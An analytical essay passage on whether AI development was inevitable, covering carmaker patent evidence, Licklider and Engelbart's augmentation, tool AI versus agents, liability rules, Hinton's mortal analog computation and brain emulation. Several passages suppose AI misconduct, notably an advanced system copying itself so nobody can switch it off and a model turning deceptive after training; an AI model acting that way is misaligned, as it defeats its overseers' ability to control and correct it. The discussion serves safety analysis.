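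The effect of fuel prices is hard to isolate, because a price rise may coincide with a recession or a change of government. The researchers therefore compared carmakers that depend on different markets. They gave each company a weight for each country, estimated from where it had filed patents. Suppose the United States has a weight of 80 percent for one company and 20 percent for another. If American fuel becomes 10 percent more expensive and prices elsewhere stay the same, the first company faces a rise of roughly 8 percent and the second a rise of 2 percent. If higher prices encourage clean inventions, the first company should shift towards them more.

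Companies with more clean patents went on to produce more clean inventions, and the same pattern held for dirty ones. Companies also tended to invent the same kind of technology as other inventors in the countries where their own inventors worked. But higher fuel prices moved companies towards clean inventions and away from dirty ones. The results were similar for fuel taxes alone, which governments control directly.

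Their economic model explains why a company's history can matter. A carmaker with good petrol engines sells more petrol cars, so each further improvement earns money on more sales. But an engine that is already good is harder to improve. The benefit of higher sales outweighs this difficulty when customers readily switch between petrol and electric cars, since a small improvement then attracts many buyers. When customers switch readily, a fuel tax also moves more of them to electric cars. The conditions that strengthen path dependence can therefore make it easier to redirect innovation.

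This is better evidence than a single famous case because thousands of inventors faced different prices and had different histories. But it covers patents, not the cars people bought, and it ends in 2005, before electric cars sold in large numbers. Electric and petrol cars also do the same job, so the study bears on the claim about methods but can't show whether a society without petrol engines would have wanted cars.

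Customers' values, as well as prices, influence which technologies companies develop. *Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices* (Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues, 2023) examined patents by 7,060 car-industry companies in 25 countries and found that companies whose customers cared more about the environment produced more clean inventions. The effect was larger under strong competition, because a cleaner car let a company compete on something other than price. This complicates the idea that competition makes people's values irrelevant. Competition rewards whatever customers and governments will pay for, which can include safety, though Nielsen argues that it does so less reliably when the danger falls on outsiders.

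The car study also makes the evidence on simultaneous invention less discouraging. If inventors are largely interchangeable, persuading one of them to stop achieves little, since another will soon make the same thing. But interchangeable inventors also respond to the same prices and laws, so changing those can shift the whole industry. A government can tax fuel to influence carmakers, but with AI it would first have to decide which kinds were dangerous, and Nielsen's doubts about sorting technologies apply to that decision.

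### What this means for AI

The determinists' evidence is most convincing when applied to a single company. Kelly cites a study of patent disputes over nearly simultaneous inventions. In 45 percent of them, both sides could prove they had a working model within six months of each other, and in 70 percent within a year. Disputes are more likely when a race is close, so these figures exaggerate how close most races are. If leading AI companies are about as close, a company that stops alone will delay AI by perhaps a year. Barnett and colleagues say that the only real choice is whether to hasten full automation or wait for others to do it. That may be true for one company, but governments acting together have more options.

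Their evidence is much weaker for the claim about aims. Neither the Soviet, Chilean and Japanese programmes nor even a long list of independent AI projects could show what a society without digital computers would do. To find out, we would need industrial societies that went without such computers for a long time, and there are none. The nearest substitutes are the machines of Torres Quevedo and Ashby.

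The case for inevitability therefore requires both that industrial societies would have adopted digital computers and that societies with digital computers pursue AI. Zuse's independent invention and the practical advantages of digital machines make the first step likely. The second is also plausible, even allowing for how much countries borrowed from one another. But two likely steps can still leave a considerable chance of another outcome. If, to use invented numbers, each step had an independent 80 percent chance of happening within a century, the chance of both happening would be only 64 percent.

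A society could also reach AI later rather than never, and this possibility matters more for safety than Mechanize's comparison with a stream suggests. Suppose that in one history dangerous AI arrives in 2030 and a reliable defence against it arrives in 2040. In another history, analog computing lasts longer, so AI arrives in 2045, but the defence still arrives in 2040. Both societies end up with the same technologies, but only the first spends ten years exposed to dangerous AI without a reliable defence.

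The delay helps only if work on the defence can continue without the AI. If engineers can't develop the defence until they have dangerous systems to study, postponing AI to 2045 postpones the defence to 2055 and leaves the same ten years of exposure. Some protections, such as secure software and stronger public institutions, can be developed before dangerous AI exists, but others, such as methods for detecting deception in a particular kind of model, probably can't.

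## Augmentation and tool AI on digital machines

People can also use existing digital computers for something other than AI. From about 1960, some American researchers worked on augmentation, the use of computers to make people more capable rather than to act in their place. Their work helps test whether digital computing leads people towards AI in particular. It also anticipates a current proposal called tool AI, whose supporters would keep today's computers and neural networks but limit what these systems do on their own.

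### Licklider and Engelbart

In 1957 the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider tracked how he spent his working hours. About 85 percent of his "thinking" time went to getting ready to think, mostly by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he wanted to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech over noise, but no two experimenters had measured the noise the same way. He needed several hours to convert their figures and then a few seconds to see the answer.

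In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) proposed that computers take over this preparation. People would set goals, suggest hypotheses and judge results, while the computer searched, calculated and ran simulations. He had studied only himself and admitted that the sample was inadequate, but the possible gain is large even if his figure is too high. If preparation took 85 hours of a 100-hour project, a computer that did it ten times as fast would cut the total to 8.5 + 15 = 23.5 hours.

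The computers of 1960 were badly suited to this because people had to prepare a complete program and then wait for the result. Licklider imagined a commander trying to direct a battle this way. The commander describes his problem today, spends tomorrow with a programmer and gets 20 feet of printed numbers next week, long after the battle has started. Licklider wanted people and computers to respond to each other immediately. Since a large computer was too expensive for one person, he supported time-sharing, in which a computer switches between many users so quickly that each seems to have it to themselves.

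He didn't think the partnership would last forever, because machines alone might eventually do most thinking better than people. He cited an Air Force study group that expected no AI of much military use before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he said the fifteen might be ten or 500. On this view, augmentation is a stage on the way to AI rather than a permanent alternative.

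Douglas Engelbart, an engineer at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), had a more detailed plan. His *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962) describes an architect who designs a building on a screen with the help of a computer he calls his "clerk". The architect draws an excavation in a hillside, and the clerk shows it from above or from the road. The clerk also calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings, and the architect decides what to do about the window.

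Engelbart saw the computer as one part of a system that also included people's language, working methods and training. A change in one part could make changes in the others worthwhile. He illustrated this with an imaginary writing machine. A writer runs a pencil-like reader over a typed line, and the machine types a copy. At first this only saves retyping. But a writer who can easily rearrange old drafts can put down ideas in any order and sort them later, which makes more complicated arguments practical. Keeping files of notes to reuse then becomes worthwhile too. Cut and paste in word processors later did much the same thing.

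He also expected early progress to speed up later progress. He planned to start with whatever brought the quickest gains, such as better tools for programmers, and use the improved skills to make further gains. Augmentation could therefore have increasing returns too.

On 9 December 1968, Engelbart demonstrated his system at a computer conference in San Francisco. The Doug Engelbart Institute's *Doug's Great Demo* gives the length as 90 minutes. He used a mouse, followed links between documents and worked on a shared text with colleagues at SRI, whom the audience could see on a 22-foot screen. The computer was 30 miles away, according to DARPA's *on line system*.

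### One agency, two aims

In 1962 Licklider joined the Defense Department's ARPA to set up a computing research programme, whose annual budget exceeded the combined spending of all other government-supported agencies on such research. ARPA funded AI research at MIT, as well as time-sharing and augmentation. Engelbart and English's film *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968) lists ARPA, NASA and an Air Force centre as joint sponsors on its opening slide. According to the Computer History Museum, Licklider's protégé Robert Taylor funded Engelbart first from NASA and then from ARPA.

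One agency therefore supported two aims in the same decade and on the same kind of computer. This weakens the usual argument for the claim about aims, that people want what their machines make easy to imagine, because digital machines evidently made it easy to imagine a clerk as well as an artificial mind. But the strict claim survives, because the United States still pursued AI. A country that had plenty of digital computers but did not pursue AI would refute it.

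Augmentation also did well on digital computers. Personal computers, word processors and the internet are tools that people direct themselves, and for decades they reached far more people than AI did. So if AI is now overtaking augmentation, the choice of digital computers in the 1940s can't be the whole reason.

### Did ideas and funders decide?

If the same machines can serve either aim, something else must determine how much effort each gets. Some writers think ideas matter most. In *AI is an Ideology, Not a Technology*, Weyl and Lanier (2020) compare belief in AI to technocracy and central planning, because all three would replace most human judgment with systems built by a small technical elite.

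The WIRED article treats AI as one of several competing philosophies of what computers are for. Suppose a program can tell cats from dogs. We could say that the machine has learned to see, or that many people supplied examples that defined the difference between a cat and a dog. The second description gives credit to people and makes it easier to ask who is responsible for mistakes, but it doesn't change the program. A system that can run a company without supervision is equally dangerous under either description, so changing the philosophy makes people safer only if they then build something else.

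*How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021) explains how an idea could influence what people build. It finds that the leading AI companies share three commitments: to outperform people, to do so without human help, and to centralise money and decisions. The third follows from the first two. If success means that the machine manages alone, its builders look more successful when they put more resources into the machine and involve fewer people, so power ends up with a few engineers. The paper's example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI developed with $1 billion from Microsoft and about 150 employees, or nearly $7 million per employee. The paper estimates that the Soviet planning agency had roughly the same ratio of investment to staff in 1975.

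They also use economic history. From 1947 to 1987, new technology created about as much work for people as it took away, but afterwards it took away more. They cite an estimate that automation accounts for 50 to 70 percent of the later rise in wage inequality. This is good evidence that technology can either support workers or replace them, but weaker evidence that the idea of AI caused the change, since they concede that the automation of this period did not rely on the tools people now call AI.

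Siddarth and colleagues consider neural networks useful but see danger in the race to surpass people. They would therefore change the goal of AI development while keeping the existing machines. Their article isn't independent support for Weyl and Lanier's, because Weyl co-wrote both.

Evgeny Morozov puts more of the blame on funders. In his Boston Review essay *The AI We Deserve*, he argues that Cold War armies, companies and government offices wanted machines that would do clerical work quickly and without mistakes. He calls them the Efficiency Lobby and asks what computer scientists would have built without their influence. His best evidence comes from John McCarthy, who later wrote that American AI would have grown much more slowly if its supporters had needed to convince committees of other scientists first. Military officials could simply decide that AI was relevant to defence.

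McCarthy's remark suggests that a few funders greatly affected the pace of AI research. But ARPA also paid for Engelbart's mouse, so military money alone can't explain why anyone preferred AI.

Morozov's alternative starts with a story by the engineer and novelist Hans Otto Storm. A Stone Age man walking with no particular purpose notices a stone shaped rather like a spearhead, and only then thinks of making a spear. Morozov wants technology to support this kind of discovery instead of only helping people reach goals they already have. He cites Chile's Cybersyn and Oscar Varsavsky, an Argentine scientist who wanted citizens to use computer models to compare ways their country could develop.

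Storm's story fits the claim about aims better than it fits Morozov's explanation. If people can get the idea for a spear from seeing a stone, they can get the idea for an artificial mind from using a digital computer, whoever pays for it. Morozov could answer that a general and a schoolteacher would see different uses for the same computer, and that generals had the computers because of the Cold War.

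### The replies to Morozov

Boston Review published Morozov's essay with several replies, which the Brian Eno fan site More Dark Than Shark reprints. Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, points out that the military programme Morozov blames also led to personal computing and the internet. Licklider shared some of Morozov's hopes. Plurality's *The Lost Dao* quotes Licklider as writing that the public should have the means to take part in decisions about computing.

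Tang then argues that the protests against military research backfired because Congress restricted the Defense Department to research with a direct military purpose, which narrowed ARPA's interests and benefited AI. This is doubtful because ARPA had been funding AI generously since 1963, years before the restrictions.

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders raise probably the most damaging objection. Early AI mostly didn't work, and its funders gave up on it several times. Today's systems come from companies and venture capitalists who expect to make money from them. Without the Cold War, there might therefore have been less AI in the 1960s but much the same AI in the 2020s. Military money did pay to train researchers and build university departments, so it may have made modern AI arrive sooner, but Morozov's argument depends on a larger effect than that.

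Sarah Myers West and Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute argue that a few firms own most of the data and computing power and benefit when everyone treats a bigger model as a better one, so they might favour large models. This supports a social explanation for AI's methods, but it does less to explain why customers want AI at all.

Terry Winograd, a computer scientist who moved from AI to designing tools for people, agrees that there were alternatives from the start. In 1953, for example, Gordon Pask and Robin McKinnon-Wood built Musicolour, a machine that turned a musician's playing into a light show and adapted to the player. But Winograd would rather follow Engelbart than Pask, and he doubts governments would control AI better than companies do.

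Morozov answers that he wants a national political project outside capitalism, not more playful AI. The project would use some of the same technology to develop people's own judgment and imagination. This makes his proposal a poor safety measure for the near future, since a country would have to change its economic system first. The Ideas Letter's *A Real Political Economy of Technology* describes Morozov as favouring open-ended experiments with AI over purposes that people have agreed on together. This is also a problem for safety, because experiments that work well for finding new uses for a stone are a bad way to find out whether a technology can cause a disaster.

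### Tool AI

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from technology, has a narrower proposal. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the greatest danger comes from combining three properties:

- **autonomy**, the ability to pursue a goal without supervision
- **generality**, the ability to do many kinds of task
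- **intelligence**, or how well the system does them

A system that has all three properties at a high level could replace people in most work, and it could resist them if its goals differed from theirs. Aguirre wants to stop short of such systems and build tools that lack at least one of the properties.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | High |
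| Self-driving car | High | Low | High |
| Chatbot that only answers questions | Low | High | High |
| System that could run most companies alone | High | High | High |

The first three are tools in Aguirre's sense, although a self-driving car makes thousands of decisions without consulting a person. He argues that tools can provide most of what people want from AI, including new medicines and faster research, without creating something that nobody can control.

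Tool AI reduces the danger of a machine acting on its own, but not necessarily the danger of its owner misusing it. A narrow program that designs proteins could help someone make a toxin. Licklider used a battle as his example of a partnership between people and computers. The case for tool AI is therefore stronger for people who worry mainly about losing control of machines than for those who worry mainly about misuse.

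Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed another design in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their Scientist AI would explain the world without trying to change it. One part would propose theories that fit the data and estimate how likely each is to be true. Another would use those theories to answer questions.

An ordinary language model learns to continue what people have written, and further training teaches it to give answers that people rate highly. Both kinds of training can reward a false but convincing answer. A Scientist AI would instead treat each human statement as something to explain. If an advertisement calls a drug safe, the system would estimate how likely the company would be to write that if the drug were dangerous.

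It could also act as a guardrail for an AI agent. Suppose the agent is about to mix two chemicals. One theory, with a 90 percent chance of being true, predicts no danger. Another, with a 10 percent chance, predicts a 30 percent chance of an explosion. The overall risk is 0.1 × 0.3, or 3 percent. If the limit is 1 percent, the guardrail blocks the action even though the more likely theory predicts no danger.

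Bengio and colleagues had earlier tried a guardrail of this kind on a simulated slot machine that could explode. In a simulation that small, a program can list every theory and calculate its probability exactly. Nobody can do that for the real world, so a practical version would have to estimate the probabilities with a neural network, and those estimates might leave out the theory that predicts the disaster. In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit organisation, LawZero, to develop the idea. Until someone shows that Scientist AI works with large models, its advantages remain theoretical, like those of the paper reactors Rickover described.

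### Why tools become agents

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which shows a route and lets the driver decide whether to take it. The writer Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that such tools will lose to agents, because agents are more useful and more intelligent.

The first half of his argument concerns speed. In Licklider's hypothetical project, the person spends 15 hours thinking and the computer spends 8.5 hours preparing. If the computer becomes another ten times as fast, its part falls to 0.85 hours, and the person accounts for 95 percent of the remaining time. Each further speedup increases that share. A competitor who lets the computer do the thinking as well could finish the project much sooner.

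The second half concerns learning. A tool works with whatever information someone gives it, whereas an agent can choose what to find out next. Suppose a program has to identify a secret number between 1 and 1,000,000 by asking whether the secret number is larger than some other number. If the program chooses its questions, it can halve the possibilities each time and needs at most 20, but if the questions are random, it needs about 1.5 million on average. The gap is rarely this large in real problems, but the same reasoning applies to choosing experiments, looking up documents or deciding which calculation to try. An agent that does these things well should give better answers than a tool that can't do them.

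Turning a tool into an agent is also easy. If a chatbot can suggest the next step, a short program can carry it out, send the chatbot the result and prompt it for the next step. Coding agents work roughly like this, editing a program, running it, reading the error message and trying again. So whether a language model is a tool depends less on the model than on what somebody connects it to.

The market has moved largely as Branwen predicted. ChatGPT could only answer questions when it appeared in 2022. During 2025, the leading AI companies began selling agents that write software, browse the web and fill in forms. Programmers have adopted them quickly, and many now review an agent's finished work instead of approving each line.

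Agents have not displaced assistants everywhere. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, samples their use and records whether people hand over a task or work through it with the model. According to a January 2026 report, people handed over the task in 45 percent of conversations on the chat service in November 2025, slightly less than in August. Among companies that had built Claude into their own software, the figure was 77 percent in August. These figures come from one seller, and having a model draft a letter isn't the same as letting an agent send it. But they fit Branwen's argument, because people delegate most where nobody is at a keyboard to be consulted.

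Some of the remaining demand for assistants may be temporary. If an agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time and can't correct its mistakes, it finishes a 100-step task without an error only 37 percent of the time, so a sensible user checks its work. At 99.9 percent per step, it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and checking starts to seem like wasted effort. People may therefore stop supervising agents just as they become capable enough to do serious harm.

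### Rules that would keep tools competitive

Branwen's argument is about what users gain, so it is weakest where other people bear the costs and a law could make the user pay them. Suppose an agent saves a company $50 per job compared with a tool. The agent causes $1 million of damage to outsiders once in every 10,000 jobs, an average of $100 per job. The tool does so once in every 100,000 jobs, an average of $10 per job.

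| Rule | Agent's saving per job | Extra damage the company pays for | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $50 | $0 | Agent, by $50 |
| Full liability | $50 | $90 | Tool, by $40 |
| Full liability, but the company goes bankrupt after paying $200,000 | $50 | $18 | Agent, by $32 |

With full liability, the company would choose the tool even without a ban on the agent. Aguirre similarly proposes that developers of systems combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence should pay for the harm they cause even if they weren't careless, while makers of tools would face lighter rules. Liability also needs compulsory insurance because, as the last row shows, a company that can't pay for a disaster has little reason to avoid it.

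Insurance also has limits, because no insurer could cover a catastrophe that killed millions of people, and nobody could collect after one that ended civilisation. Governments would have to require permission before anyone builds or releases a system that poses risks of that size. Aguirre suggests limits on the computing power that companies may use to train and run a model. But a fixed limit weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell to a third each year, then after three years a company could do within the limit what would originally have taken 27 times as much computing power.

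Companies could satisfy the simpler-sounding rule that a person must approve an agent's actions by adding an "approve all" button. Someone who approves 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. A useful rule would also have to limit how many actions one person may approve, which would reduce the savings from using the agent. That reduction is intended, but it gives companies a strong reason to lobby against the rule.

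Workers can sometimes keep AI as a tool without a new law. In his reply to Morozov, the journalist Brian Merchant describes how American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 and won a three-year contract that let them decide how to use AI in their own writing. He notes that their union is unusually powerful, and many illustrators and copywriters are freelancers with no such union.

Competition between countries is harder to deal with. A country with a large market can require foreign companies that sell there to follow its rules, but it can't make a rival's army use the slower system. Barnett and colleagues would expect the agents to win for that reason. To keep to tool AI, countries would then need an agreement that each side could check, which is difficult with software. Anyone who obtains a capable model can copy it exactly and add the few lines of code that turn it into an agent, so the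 rules have to control every copy.

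## Analog hardware that cannot copy what it learns

Rules for tool AI would be easier to enforce if nobody could copy a trained model. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has described a kind of analog computer that would make such copying useless. Each machine would learn settings that worked only on its own hardware, so its knowledge would be lost when it broke. He calls this *mortal computation*. Some people infer that AI on such machines would be safer. If they are right, a different computing paradigm could have made AI less dangerous even if society had pursued AI just as eagerly.

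### Immortal and mortal machines

Hinton explains in *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* that engineers designed digital computers to do exactly what people tell them. Every machine must therefore carry out an instruction in the same way, which takes precise manufacturing and a lot of energy. In return, the same model can run on physically different machines. Hinton calls such a model immortal because it can outlast any particular computer as long as someone keeps a copy of its weights.

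A computer that learns from examples doesn't need exact instructions, so it could use cheap, low-power analog parts that all differ slightly. Training would find settings that work with those particular parts, but the same settings would fail in another machine.

Suppose a network needs to multiply a signal by 0.88. In machine A, one part makes signals 10 percent too strong, so training sets its weight to 0.8, because 0.8 × 1.1 = 0.88. The matching part in machine B makes signals 20 percent too weak, so copying the weight of 0.8 to B would multiply the signal by 0.64 instead. Engineers could measure and correct an error this simple, but Hinton means hardware whose quirks nobody can describe well.

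A mortal machine can still pass on what it has learned if a newer machine receives the same inputs and learns to imitate its outputs. Hinton calls this "a slow and painful process".

Digital copies can share what they learn much more quickly by averaging their weights. Suppose two copies start with one weight at 0.50. One reads medical texts and would raise the weight to 0.54, while the other reads legal texts and would lower it to 0.48. Both then set it to the average, 0.51, and do the same for every other weight. This works because each weight has the same function in both copies. In a talk summarised by Stellar Moments, Hinton compares the method to a thousand students who each take one university course and end up knowing the material from all thousand.

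### A trillion bits and a sentence

In CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a digital model with a trillion connections exchange about a trillion bits when they average their weights. He estimates that a sentence holds about 100 bits, so a person would need ten billion sentences to convey as much. At five seconds a sentence, that would take almost 1,600 years without a break. Sending a trillion 16-bit weights over a network link that carries 400 billion bits a second takes 40 seconds.

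These figures exaggerate the difference in useful knowledge. Many weight changes are tiny or redundant, and engineers have compressed them several hundredfold with little loss. A short sentence can also tell a well-informed listener a great deal. But even if only one bit in a thousand matters, a billion useful bits remain. Stellar Moments reports that Hinton has also used this smaller figure, which still makes sharing weights ten million times as efficient as sending a sentence.

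A bigger problem for judging whether mortal machines would be safer is that Hinton compares digital machines with people. Mortal machines wouldn't have to teach each other in sentences. Suppose one of them sorts pictures into 1,000 categories. If it gives only the best category, each picture provides at most about 10 bits to the machine it teaches. If it gives a probability for every category, at 8 bits each, a picture can provide up to 8,000 bits. A trillion bits would then take at least 125 million pictures, or about a day and a half at 1,000 pictures a second. Real teaching would be slower, because the answers overlap and the learner is imperfect, but it could still be far quicker than a human education.

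Mortal machines could also pool their learning by sharing data, though this would take more computation. If 1,000 digital copies each study a different collection of texts and average their weights, they need only 1,000 rounds of study in total. A thousand mortal machines would each have to study all 1,000 collections, which takes a million rounds. If each round used a thousandth of the energy, the total energy would be the same, but the learning would take much longer.

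### Learning without a model of the hardware

Mortal machines would also need a different way to learn. Backpropagation traces errors back through the network, and *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) points out that this requires perfect knowledge of the calculation that produced the answer. That knowledge isn't available for an analog machine whose exact behavior is unknown. If the training program overestimates the response of each of 20 layers by 10 percent, its estimate of how much a weight in the earliest layer affects the error will be about 6.7 times too large (1.1^20).

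The simplest alternative is to change one weight slightly, see whether the answer improves, and keep the change if it does. This requires no knowledge of the hardware, but testing every weight once in a network with a million weights would take a million trials.

In 2022 Hinton proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which trains each layer separately. He was partly trying to explain the brain. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) gives his reason as the lack of convincing evidence that the cortex sends error signals backwards as backpropagation does.

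To learn handwritten digits, for example, the network trains on some images with the right label and others with a wrong one, such as a 7 labelled "3". Each layer has a *goodness*, the sum of the squares of its units' outputs. Suppose a layer's three units output 1, 2 and 0 for a correctly labelled image, so its goodness is 1 + 4 + 0 = 5. For a wrongly labelled image they output 2, 1 and 1, giving 6. Training adjusts the layer's weights to raise goodness for correctly labelled images and lower it for wrongly labelled ones. To classify a new image, the program tries the image with each of the ten labels and chooses the label with the highest goodness.

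Training each layer still requires knowing roughly how its own weights affect its outputs, but it no longer requires accurate knowledge of the other layers. The algorithm is called Forward-Forward because it runs the network forwards twice, once with right labels and once with wrong ones.

In Hinton's first tests, the algorithm got about 1.4 percent of handwritten digits wrong, similar to backpropagation in a comparable network. On small colour photographs, a harder problem, its best error rate was 41 percent, compared with 37 percent for backpropagation.

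Others have since extended the method. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* applied it to film reviews, and *The Predictive Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2023) describes a version that takes three forward passes and might suit analog chips. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) builds on a variant that no longer needs the wrong examples, so one pass is enough. None of these has replaced backpropagation for large models, and Hinton says that backpropagation "scales much better" than any procedure yet found for analog hardware.

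This is good support for the claim about methods. A society that had only mortal machines could hardly have relied on backpropagation, and its AI would probably have developed more slowly. But it is hard to say how much more slowly, because researchers have put far more work into backpropagation than into its rivals.

### Analog chips with copied weights

An analog machine isn't necessarily mortal, because many analog chips run a network already trained on a digital computer. They often store each weight as an electrical conductance. A voltage across it produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that flow into the same wire add up. With voltages of 1 and 2 and conductances of 3 and 0.5, the wire carries a current of 1 × 3 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The chip does the arithmetic where it stores the weights, so it saves the energy a digital chip uses to fetch them.

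In 2025 Microsoft researchers demonstrated an analog computer that multiplies using light from tiny LEDs. It classified simple images, and they projected that a larger version could be about 100 times as energy-efficient as leading graphics chips. But the prototype handled only 256 weights at a time. The researchers trained its networks on a digital simulation of the machine and then loaded the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights could load them into another such machine.

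The same year, IBM researchers and their colleagues retrained two small language models, the larger with 3.8 billion weights, to tolerate the noise of analog chips. The researchers simulated the noise instead of running the models on a chip, and both models did about as well as ordinary digital versions with weights rounded to 4 bits. Another group designed an analog circuit for attention and estimated from simulations that it could use as little as one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics chip needs for that operation.

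A circuit that American physicists described in 2024 comes closer to what Hinton has in mind. Its 32 adjustable elements changed their own settings during training, without a processor to calculate the changes. It could learn tasks far simpler than a language model's, such as switching on when exactly one of two inputs was on.

Companies have good reasons to prefer chips whose learned weights can be copied to other chips. A manufacturer that sells a million hearing aids would like to train one network and load it into all of them. If each hearing aid had to learn for an hour in the factory, the manufacturer would need a million hours of training, and some devices would learn worse than others. Much of analog hardware's energy saving comes from doing arithmetic where the weights are stored, which is also possible on chips that allow copying.

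### What Hinton concludes

Hinton argues that digital AI may be more dangerous because it can learn much faster than people. This was part of why he began to warn about AI, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*. An overview slide reproduced in *[LLM][Hinton] Will digital intelligence replace biological intelligence* (2024) lists as a topic why the difference between digital and analog networks is "so scary".

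But his proposed remedy concerns what AI systems want. He thinks people probably couldn't stop a digital superintelligence that wanted control, so he considers the most urgent research question to be how to ensure that it never wants it. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that at a conference in New York in May 2026, he called for AI that cares about people and complained that hardly anyone was working on it. He also describes mortal computation as more efficient but less powerful, which makes it unappealing to a company that wants the most capable AI.

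In *The Ethics of Analog AI*, Kiener, Bozenhard and colleagues (2026) also argue that analog AI could be safer, for three reasons. First, an advanced AI system might copy itself to other computers so that nobody could switch it off, which would be much harder if its weights worked on only one machine. Second, developers would find it harder to merge analog systems or let them pool what they learn, so fewer dangerous abilities might emerge unexpectedly. Third, they expect analog systems to be easier to confine because each does a narrow job with a program fixed in its hardware.

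Their points about copying and merging apply to mortal machines, but not to an analog chip that runs weights from a file. The point about narrow jobs describes present analog chips and may not apply to better ones. A mortal machine that could hold a conversation and use the internet would have as many ways to affect the world as a digital one.

A list of digital advantages in Genewein, Franklin and colleagues' *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a report from Google DeepMind, helps show how much danger would remain. The list compares digital AI with people. Hinton's description suggests how mortal machines would compare:

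| Digital AI's advantage over people | Would a mortal machine have it? |
|---|---|
| Faster input and output | Yes |
| Faster internal processing | Probably |
| Larger working memory | Yes, with a digital memory attached |
| Moving to a different computer | No |
| Exact copies and backups | No |
| Fast sharing of what it learns | Only by sharing data and answers |

A mortal machine could still think faster and remember more than any person. If a single machine could do serious harm alone, its inability to make copies would not do much to prevent it.

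### Is a machine safer if nobody can copy it?

Mortal hardware would help most against theft and escape. In the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton calls it "crazy" to release the weights of large models, because people can then retrain them to carry out cyber-attacks or design viruses. A mortal machine's weights would be nearly useless to a thief without the machine, but someone with access to it could still train another model to imitate its answers.

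Mortality also makes a dangerous system easier to get rid of. If the police seize a digital model, they can't know whether another copy exists. A mortal machine is in one place, and destroying it destroys what it learned, unless it has already taught another machine.

But the same property makes such a machine harder to test. Suppose a company sells 10,000 mortal machines, each trained separately, and one in 1,000 has learned a dangerous behavior. If inspectors test 100 machines at random, they have about a 90 percent chance (0.999^100) of finding none of the ten dangerous ones. With 10,000 copies of a digital model, testing one is close to testing them all. But any fault the inspectors miss will be in every copy, so all 10,000 could fail at once.

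Inspectors would also find it harder to see how a mortal machine reached a decision. Researchers who study digital networks can read every weight, change one signal and run the same calculation again. Kiener and colleagues concede that noise makes analog calculations hard to repeat and that continuous signals make it hard to identify the step that led to a result. They hope future analog systems will copy the brain's division into specialised parts, which might make the whole system easier to understand. But engineers could divide a digital network this way too, so this isn't an advantage of analog hardware.

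Hinton also says that if people suspect an AI model of discriminating against prisoners who apply for parole, they can freeze its weights and measure how it treats different groups. He contrasts this with people, who may behave differently when they know someone is measuring them. A mortal machine would fall between the two, because its owner could stop it from learning during the test, but heat and ageing parts might still change its behaviour afterwards.

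Developers would also lose their backups. If a digital model becomes deceptive after a week of further training, its developers can restore the previous week's version and compare the two. The owner of a mortal machine might be able to record its settings and restore them to the same machine, but only if its parts hadn't changed since. If the machine had broken, nobody could reconstruct it to find out what went wrong. Developers can send a safety improvement to every copy of a digital model overnight, but they would have to teach it to each mortal machine separately.

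Kiener and colleagues conclude that analog AI is better when the main concern is preventing dangerous abilities, and digital AI is better when the system must reliably follow particular values. They suggest analog AI for work on biotechnology and general AI. This division is hard to apply because the systems with the most dangerous abilities also most need to follow their developers' values reliably. If an AI system could design viruses, we would want to stop the system from spreading and also be sure that it would refuse to design a deadly virus.

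Developers can also get some of the protection without mortal hardware by encrypting a digital model's weights so that only approved chips can run them. They can still back up and test the model themselves. A skilled attacker might break the encryption, whereas a mortal machine's knowledge depends on its physical parts. But a developer who mainly fears theft loses far less by using encryption than by giving up backpropagation and exact copies.

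Low energy use is the main selling point of mortal machines and also the most awkward part of the case for them. If they cut the energy needed for training to a hundredth, a training site that now draws 100 megawatts would need 1 megawatt, about as much as 800 American homes. A government that wanted to limit AI could easily miss a site of that size.

Analog chips that only run finished models wouldn't make training cheaper, but they would make it cheaper to run AI in far more places. Their weights come from a file, so they would have none of the protection that comes from hardware being unable to copy what it learns. Companies also have more reason to build these chips than any other analog kind.

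## Brain emulation, living neurons and enhanced people

Hinton's mortal machines would resemble brains in that nobody could copy what they learn. Other proposals stay closer to biology. Engineers could simulate a particular brain on a computer, compute with living nerve cells, or make people themselves more intelligent. Supporters of emulation and enhancement hope for greater intelligence that keeps human values, which an AI system might not have.

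### From a preserved brain to a running program

A whole brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behaviour. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes how to make one. Researchers record the activity of a living brain to learn how its neurons respond. After the subject dies, they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph each slice with an electron microscope and trace every neuron from slice to slice. This gives them a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which. They then write a program with the same connections, adjust it until its activity matches the recordings, and give it a real or simulated body.

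The program has to work for the same reasons as the brain. A language model trained on someone's diary might imitate the writer's style very well, but if asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

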